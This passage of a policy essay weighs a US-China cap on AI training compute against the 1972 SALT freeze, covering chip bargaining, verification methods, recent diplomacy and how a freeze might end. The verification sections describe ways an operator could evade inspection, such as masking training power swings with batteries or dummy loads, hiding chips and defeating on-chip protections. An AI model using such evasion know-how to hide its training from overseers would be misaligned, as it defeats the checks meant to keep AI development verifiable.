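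The 1972 deal overcame a similar problem because a Soviet lead in launchers offset an American lead in warheads and bombers. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and supplies most of the world's processed rare earths, which American industry needs, but neither advantage would compensate China as warheads compensated the United States. A cap on compute would make cheap electricity less useful for training, and rare earths give China bargaining power without improving its models.

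The negotiators could instead offset the American lead by setting unequal limits. Chinese developers might be allowed to train until they matched the best existing American model, much as the Soviet Union could finish the silos it had begun. The American president would then have to defend the unequal limits in Congress, as Nixon did. A less visible offset would be to restrict American companies' use of their newest models for AI research, which could otherwise widen a seven-month lead during a freeze.

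### Trading chips for restraint

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it "puts them permanently in second place". They wrote after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI industry, then offer to drop the threat in exchange for a deal that binds both countries. The obvious way to throttle that industry is to cut off its supply of advanced chips.

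This resembles Nixon's refusal to give up Safeguard, the missile defence programme, until he also got limits on offensive missiles. Chips are the closest US equivalent to Safeguard today, and Goldstein and Salib are probably right that China would want something substantial in return for accepting a cap while it is behind.

One objection to the remedy is that the United States is already doing part of what it would threaten. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Further restrictions may therefore add little pressure. Relaxing the controls would be a better offer, but the administration has shown no interest in that. It left chip controls out of its September proposal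 to China for an AI alert system (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

The threat may also lose value over time. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. The few orders suggest that Beijing would rather endure a shortage than depend on American supply. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying that the controls work, but if he is right, the United States can still use chips as a bargaining tool for some years.

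The most serious objection is that a sale of chips cannot be undone. If the freeze collapsed after two years, China would keep the chips and could use them all for training. Limiting Safeguard carried no such risk because it did not give the Soviet Union any missiles. The United States could reduce the danger by selling chips only to data centres that accept inspection, so that the sales would also help verify the freeze.

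### What satellites and power meters show

A satellite can photograph a large data centre under construction, along with its cooling equipment, backup generators and power lines. Infrared images can show whether it is running. Analysts can use the cooling and power supply to estimate how much electricity the site can use, and from that the largest number of chips it could hold, but neither the images nor the estimates show what the chips are calculating.

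An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server, network and cooling. The table gives rough figures for a 100-day training run with the chips working at half speed.

| Training compute | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2 or 3 | 3 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 230 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,300 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23,000 | 32 megawatts |

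Satellites could probably find a new building made for the 10^26 run. They could not detect the 10^24 run, which would fit in an ordinary office building and would be even easier to hide in a known data centre. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about eight hours.

Inspectors could learn a little more from the pattern of power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange data in step, so a site's power use can swing sharply within seconds. When a site serves customers, its power use tends to rise and fall with the time of day. A meter at the site might detect the difference, but an operator could hide it by using batteries or running meaningless calculations to keep the load steady. Developers have a legitimate reason to do both, because sudden swings can damage the electricity grid. Inspectors would face the same difficulty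 as Soviet analysts looking at the American shelters over Minuteman silos, which had an innocent purpose but also blocked the view.

Satellites alone could therefore support only a loose cap, near 10^26, which most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would have met. A strict cap would need people or equipment inside the data centres. The Soviet Union refused inspections during SALT and did not accept extensive ones until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. China may be just as reluctant. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China sees AI as a matter of regime and party security as well as international security.

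### Registers, inspectors and checks on the chip

A chip register would record the serial number of every advanced AI chip at the factory and track each later sale. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, which makes a register more practical. But it would have to be very accurate. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s and one per cent were missing from the register, those 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days and 10^26 in under eight months. Chips smuggled before the register began would be missing from the start. China would also have to open its own AI chip factories, whose output is growing, to inspection.

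Inspectors could visit registered sites, compare serial numbers and see how the chips are connected. To check what the chips have been doing, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick two neighbouring copies and repeat the training between them. A matching result would show that the developer had described that stretch honestly. Inspectors would still have to account for the rest of each chip's time, or the developer could declare one run and hide another. The saved copies are also the developer's most valuable secret, so the checks would have to take place in a sealed facility that both countries trusted.

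Some of the checking could be built into the chips. A server at a known place can establish a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Nvidia built optional location software for its customers in 2025. A more ambitious chip would keep a signed record of the work it had done. The record would be useful only if the owner could not forge it, even if the owner were a government with the chip in its own laboratory. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to defeat similar protections in ordinary server processors.

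Trust is as much of a problem as engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor" for tracking or remote control, which Nvidia denied. A government that suspects that American chips contain backdoors is unlikely to accept a monitoring device that only Americans have designed.

| Method | What it could establish | Main gap | Readiness |
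|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Size and power supply of large sites | Cannot show what chips are doing | In use |
| Chip register | Who holds each new chip | Older, smuggled and undeclared chips | Feasible, but needs laws and access to factories |
| Inspectors | Chips and connections at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Needs agreed access more than new technology |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Cannot show what it is doing | Software exists, but is optional |
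| Repeated training and signed records | Whether a declared run was honest | Secrecy and tampering | Research |

With this equipment, inspectors could probably verify a cap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP fairly soon if both governments admit them. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require accounting for nearly every chip, and nobody has shown that this is possible between rivals.

### More than two parties

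The governments that signed the 1972 freeze owned the missiles it covered. A cap on AI training would bind private companies, and the two governments have different kinds of control over them. Chinese developers must already register many public AI services with the authorities before release. An American president would need a new law to stop most training runs. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation meant to suppress superintelligence and would not allow it. The companies could be easier to persuade than the president, since several of their leaders have asked for a slower pace. But they are competitors, and a company that favours a general limit may still resist an inspector in its own data centre.

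Open-weight models have no counterpart in SALT. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model and train it further. China's leading developers publish many of theirs. A freeze could forbid new releases, but models already published would remain in circulation. The Scher draft would allow up to 16 H100s outside a monitored site. With that many, someone could use the draft's entire post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP to improve a downloaded model in less than five months.

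Other countries would matter more than Britain and France did in 1972. British and French missile submarines caused an argument, but neither country could have overtaken the superpowers within five years. A developer in Europe or the Gulf might catch up with a frozen frontier much sooner, perhaps with money and researchers from American or Chinese companies that wanted to escape the cap. Washington and Beijing could limit this by refusing to supply chips to any country that did not join. They would also have to count a training run against the company that ordered it, wherever the chips were, because Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad.

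### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the decision (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). At about the same time, Bessent proposed the alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng.

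Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments announced more modest results a day later. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November and called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

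These steps do not limit anyone's AI development. Lonergan notes that they include no verification or enforcement and are not arms control. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

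The expected agenda for November did not include a freeze either. Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the Chinese side, the fullest account is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Citing people close to the Chinese negotiators, it gives three likely subjects:

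- how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not
- how to give China a full part in AI governance and let more countries be heard.

The second item goes further than the American statements, because it asks for consequences when a government fails to report.

It is unclear whether the November session happened. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government has published a result. The two leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they may have considered that enough. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

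The next day Bessent announced a firmer understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military AI. The two versions are compatible, and in 2024 China had already agreed with the Biden administration that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent is the only source for the specific military commitment, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

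Chinese officials have consistently said they want joint rules. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He spoke of both developing and governing AI, and wanted it to serve "common prosperity". A two-country cap that stopped other nations from training advanced models would fit badly with that goal. None of these statements includes a proposal to limit training, and Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*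 (2026).

The public record cannot rule out a secret negotiation. In January 1971 Kissinger offered Dobrynin a missile freeze without telling the chief American negotiator. But by then Washington and Moscow had been holding formal talks on limiting those missiles for more than a year, while American and Chinese officials are still discussing which AI incidents to report. Unofficial talks are a little further along. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that American and Chinese experts meeting in Dubai in November 2025 worked through cases to agree on what "loss of control" means. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

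## How long should an AI freeze last, and how should it end?

If the United States and China agreed to cap AI training, they would also have to decide when to lift the cap. The Interim Agreement had a five-year term and no rule for what would happen when it expired. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union improvised an extension, with little harm. A gap of even a few months in an AI cap would be riskier, because developers could use it to train the models the cap had prevented.

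### Why governments choose fixed terms

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies how governments design treaties, argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that a fixed term often makes a promise easier to keep, even though it can look half-hearted. One of her examples is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. They could not have agreed on permanent quotas, but both sides could accept temporary ones. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The series of agreements lasted about 25 years and ended when its members no longer needed it.

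Her earlier model, summarised in the blog post *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), starts from the same problem: governments often do not know who will gain most from an agreement when they sign it. They can sign for a few years, see how it works and then bargain again. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tested this idea on a random sample of agreements. Governments chose fixed terms more often when the future was uncertain and when they disliked risk, and less often when such terms were burdensome.

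Fixed terms are common in international agreements. According to Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2020), just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic agreements have one. Among the 76 agreements in her sample that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain matters and to have an end date. The two SALT accords of 1972 fit that pattern.

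Koremenos's argument applies to AI too, since nobody can say how fast training methods will improve or which country would gain more from a cap. Coffee exporters could correct a bad quota in the next round, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classes the creation of a catastrophically dangerous AI model as almost impossible to reverse, because a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Koremenos's argument therefore supports a fixed term for the numerical limits in an AI agreement, because governments would need to revise them, but it gives weaker support for letting all the limits expire on one day.

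### Conditions for raising the cap

The alternative to a date is a condition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines when governments should raise a cap on training compute. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed and that some country outside the agreement might still develop frontier AI. He judges each possible condition by four tests:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks whether advanced AI has become safe to develop, even when companies try to manipulate it
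- verifiability, or whether all the parties can tell when they have met it
- sovereignty, or whether a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out
- precedent, or whether something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are his grades:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
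|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions set later by a new body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

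A time limit does badly on accuracy because the date arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is very hard to write into a treaty. Governments might, for example, require an AI system that nobody can trick into producing harmful output. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them defeating it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have raised the cap too soon.

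The other conditions are easier to check but easier to abuse. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an AI incident on purpose. If lifting the cap required a particular country to join a global AI project, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to work out the conditions for lifting the limits on AI. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the convention, an AI agreement would impose limits at the start and leave only the conditions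 for lifting them until later.

None of the treaties in Finke's survey defines what success would end it. He covers the ABM Treaty but leaves out the Interim Agreement, the closest precedent for his proposal. Its history shows that five years may not be enough to negotiate a successor, even for two governments that had already been talking for more than two years. Finke also does not say what happens if one government wants the two-year extension and the other refuses. Since his proposed agreement is supposed to end after five years, it would presumably lapse, and either side could lift the cap by refusing to extend it.

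### Four months' notice

Finke would let a government leave on four months' notice, compared with six months in the Interim Agreement. He considers a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country could overtake them. The fastest schedule for a planned data centre of about a gigawatt was 12 months, but the fastest anyone had completed a frontier data centre was about four months, so he chose four. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements. If no outside country could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

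This works for a cap set near the output of a whole frontier data centre, but not for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which about 230 H100s in an existing building could reach in 100 days. Finke acknowledges that the notice period would have to change if smaller facilities were enough.

A short notice period protects the government that leaves, but it also gives the one that stays little time to respond, a drawback he does not consider. The draft by Scher and colleagues favours those who stay. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. Few governments would leave on those terms, but a government that feared being trapped might never join.

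### If the fuller treaty is two years late

Suppose a five-year freeze starts in January 2027 with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty meant to replace it in January 2032 is not ready until January 2034. As in the earlier calculations, the best models at the start took 10^26 FLOP and methods improve sixfold a year. By 2032 the leading developers have enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy about 230,000 H100s for 100 days.

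The table shows how capable the best new model could be when the treaty arrives. It uses the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, on which frontier models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year.

| How the freeze ends | Largest run in January 2034 | Best new model, compared with the frontier of January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic lapse | 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 units above |
| Renewal by vote, both agree | 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 units above |
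| Renewal by vote, one refuses | 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 units above |
| Continuation until replaced | 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 units above |
| Cap tightens sixfold a year from 2032 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.7 units above |

Over so long a period, the order of the results means more than the exact figures.

If the freeze lapsed automatically, developers would know the end date five years in advance. They could legally build data centres, collect data and test methods in small runs, then begin a large run on 1 January 2032. By mid-April they would have a model about 1.2 units better than any they could have trained under the cap, a gain that used to take two years. They would have time for six more such runs before the treaty was ready. Finke warns that governments might need extra limits near the end of the freeze to stop these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

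The AI Futures Project calls the compute that builds up unused under an agreement "dry tinder", because it could feed a very fast burst of progress once the agreement collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that how much this matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If someone thinks unrestricted AI development is 99 per cent likely to end in human extinction, the chance of faster development later adds little risk. But for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual, a failed freeze could make things much worse.

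*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a deal that would be pointless to break. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working unless China regularly sent them coded messages. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the data centres. Congress seems very unlikely to approve this for a five-year interim agreement.

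**Renewal by vote.** A two-year extension would exactly cover the delay, if both governments wanted it. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, is a precedent, since the United States and Russia extended it by five years shortly before it was due to expire. But either side could veto an extension, and the side readier for a surge could demand concessions in return for its vote. Companies would have to prepare for a refusal anyway, so much of the preparation for a surge would go ahead. Congress could reduce the uncertainty on the American side by authorising one extension when it approved the freeze.

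**Continuation until replaced.** The cap stays in force until the new treaty takes effect, and a government that wants to end it sooner must give notice and explain why. Developers have no expiry date to prepare for. The 1977 statements had a similar effect, but either government could have withdrawn its statement without notice. The drawback is that a side content with the freeze can stall the talks indefinitely. A fixed cap also keeps loosening as methods improve. In this example, the two extra years add about 0.6 units.

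**A cap that tightens.** The cap could instead fall every year after 2031 until the two governments agreed on a treaty, so that both would lose something by delaying. For domestic rules, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a waiting period that starts at ten days and might rise to 90, because problems in more capable models may take longer to surface. A falling training cap would keep capability roughly level, but by 2034 seven H100s could exceed it in about 100 days, and inspectors could not account for every group of seven chips. Delay would then benefit the government that was better at hiding chips and give an honest one a growing reason to leave the agreement.

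Continuation is the best of these options for AI, because it does not set a date on which everyone can start a large run at once. If the talks failed for good, the governments could raise the cap in steps. On the same assumptions, raising it about fivefold a year would restore the old pace of progress without the sudden jump. Finke also envisages a series of gradual increases.

### Is five years the right length?

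In 1972, American officials expected to have a new missile submarine ready in about five years. AI developers could go through many generations of models in that time. In *How to pace the US frontier*, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding, and the group has since shortened its forecasts. In one of the group's examples, AI outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task a year and a half later. Even if coding were not fully automated until 2030, AI would reach that level around when a five-year freeze begun in January 2027 ended. Five years would therefore cover most of the period these forecasters worry about.

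People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much time they need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. He does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. If he is right, a five-year freeze may be too short for the research as well as the diplomacy.

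A longer term would also have to survive more elections and crises. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the AI 2040 scenario's own estimate of about a 48 per cent chance that its agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 28 per cent over five years and 37 per cent over seven.

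Governments can change the limits during the term. The Scher draft has no end date but calls for a review conference every three years, and its commentary says the interval may need to be shorter. Because a fixed cap loosens quickly, annual adjustments would suit AI better.

### What a short delay buys

Anthropic offers a small test of how much a pause in training achieves. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

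Lifland ran the six-week delay through his group's forecasting model and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the company could recover most of the time later. The model's inputs are very uncertain, and its estimates leave out the better security and alignment that Anthropic hoped to gain.

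Limits on the use of new models do better in the same forecasts. They slow research each time a new model appears, whereas Anthropic's delay happened once. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that the 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Using the group's model, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

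A five-year cap would not lose 95 per cent of its value in the same way, because developers could not make up for the missed large training runs until it ended. But the estimate shows how quickly they could catch up afterwards if they had continued their research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Could the stopgap become permanent?

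A freeze that never ended would benefit the companies with the best models from before the cap, because they would face weaker competition. Finke thinks somebody might spend money to keep an agreement going even after AI had become safe. In the Scher draft, the limits can be weakened only by a consensus of the executive council, so either the United States or China could block the change. The world might then lose medical and scientific advances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly for this reason and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

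A right to withdraw limits this danger, since neither government would have to stay in a freeze it considered pointless. A fixed cap would also allow some progress. Lifland would accept a long stop anyway, because he thinks nobody should build such systems until researchers are highly confident they can do it safely.

The opposite worry, that a comfortable freeze would leave nobody in a hurry to finish the treaty, has some support in the history of SALT II. But the 1972 limits blocked nothing the United States had planned to build, while an AI cap would block what several very rich companies most want to do. Those companies would press hard for a treaty that let them train large models again, and the greater danger may be that they would accept a weak one.

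### Starting in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their agreement in an appendix, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It has six stages and no dates:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
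2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how each other's chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice.

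The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 belongs roughly in the second stage, though most of the first has not happened. No limit on training applies until the fourth stage, so developers could train ever larger models during the first three. In 1972, by contrast, the freeze came first. A temporary cap could limit training sooner if it began in the third stage, at a level inspectors could already check, and became stricter as the tests succeeded.

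The freeze could start earlier, but the AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it was complying. If engineers first developed a way to modify data centres to run existing models but not train new ones, hospitals and businesses could keep using AI during the freeze.
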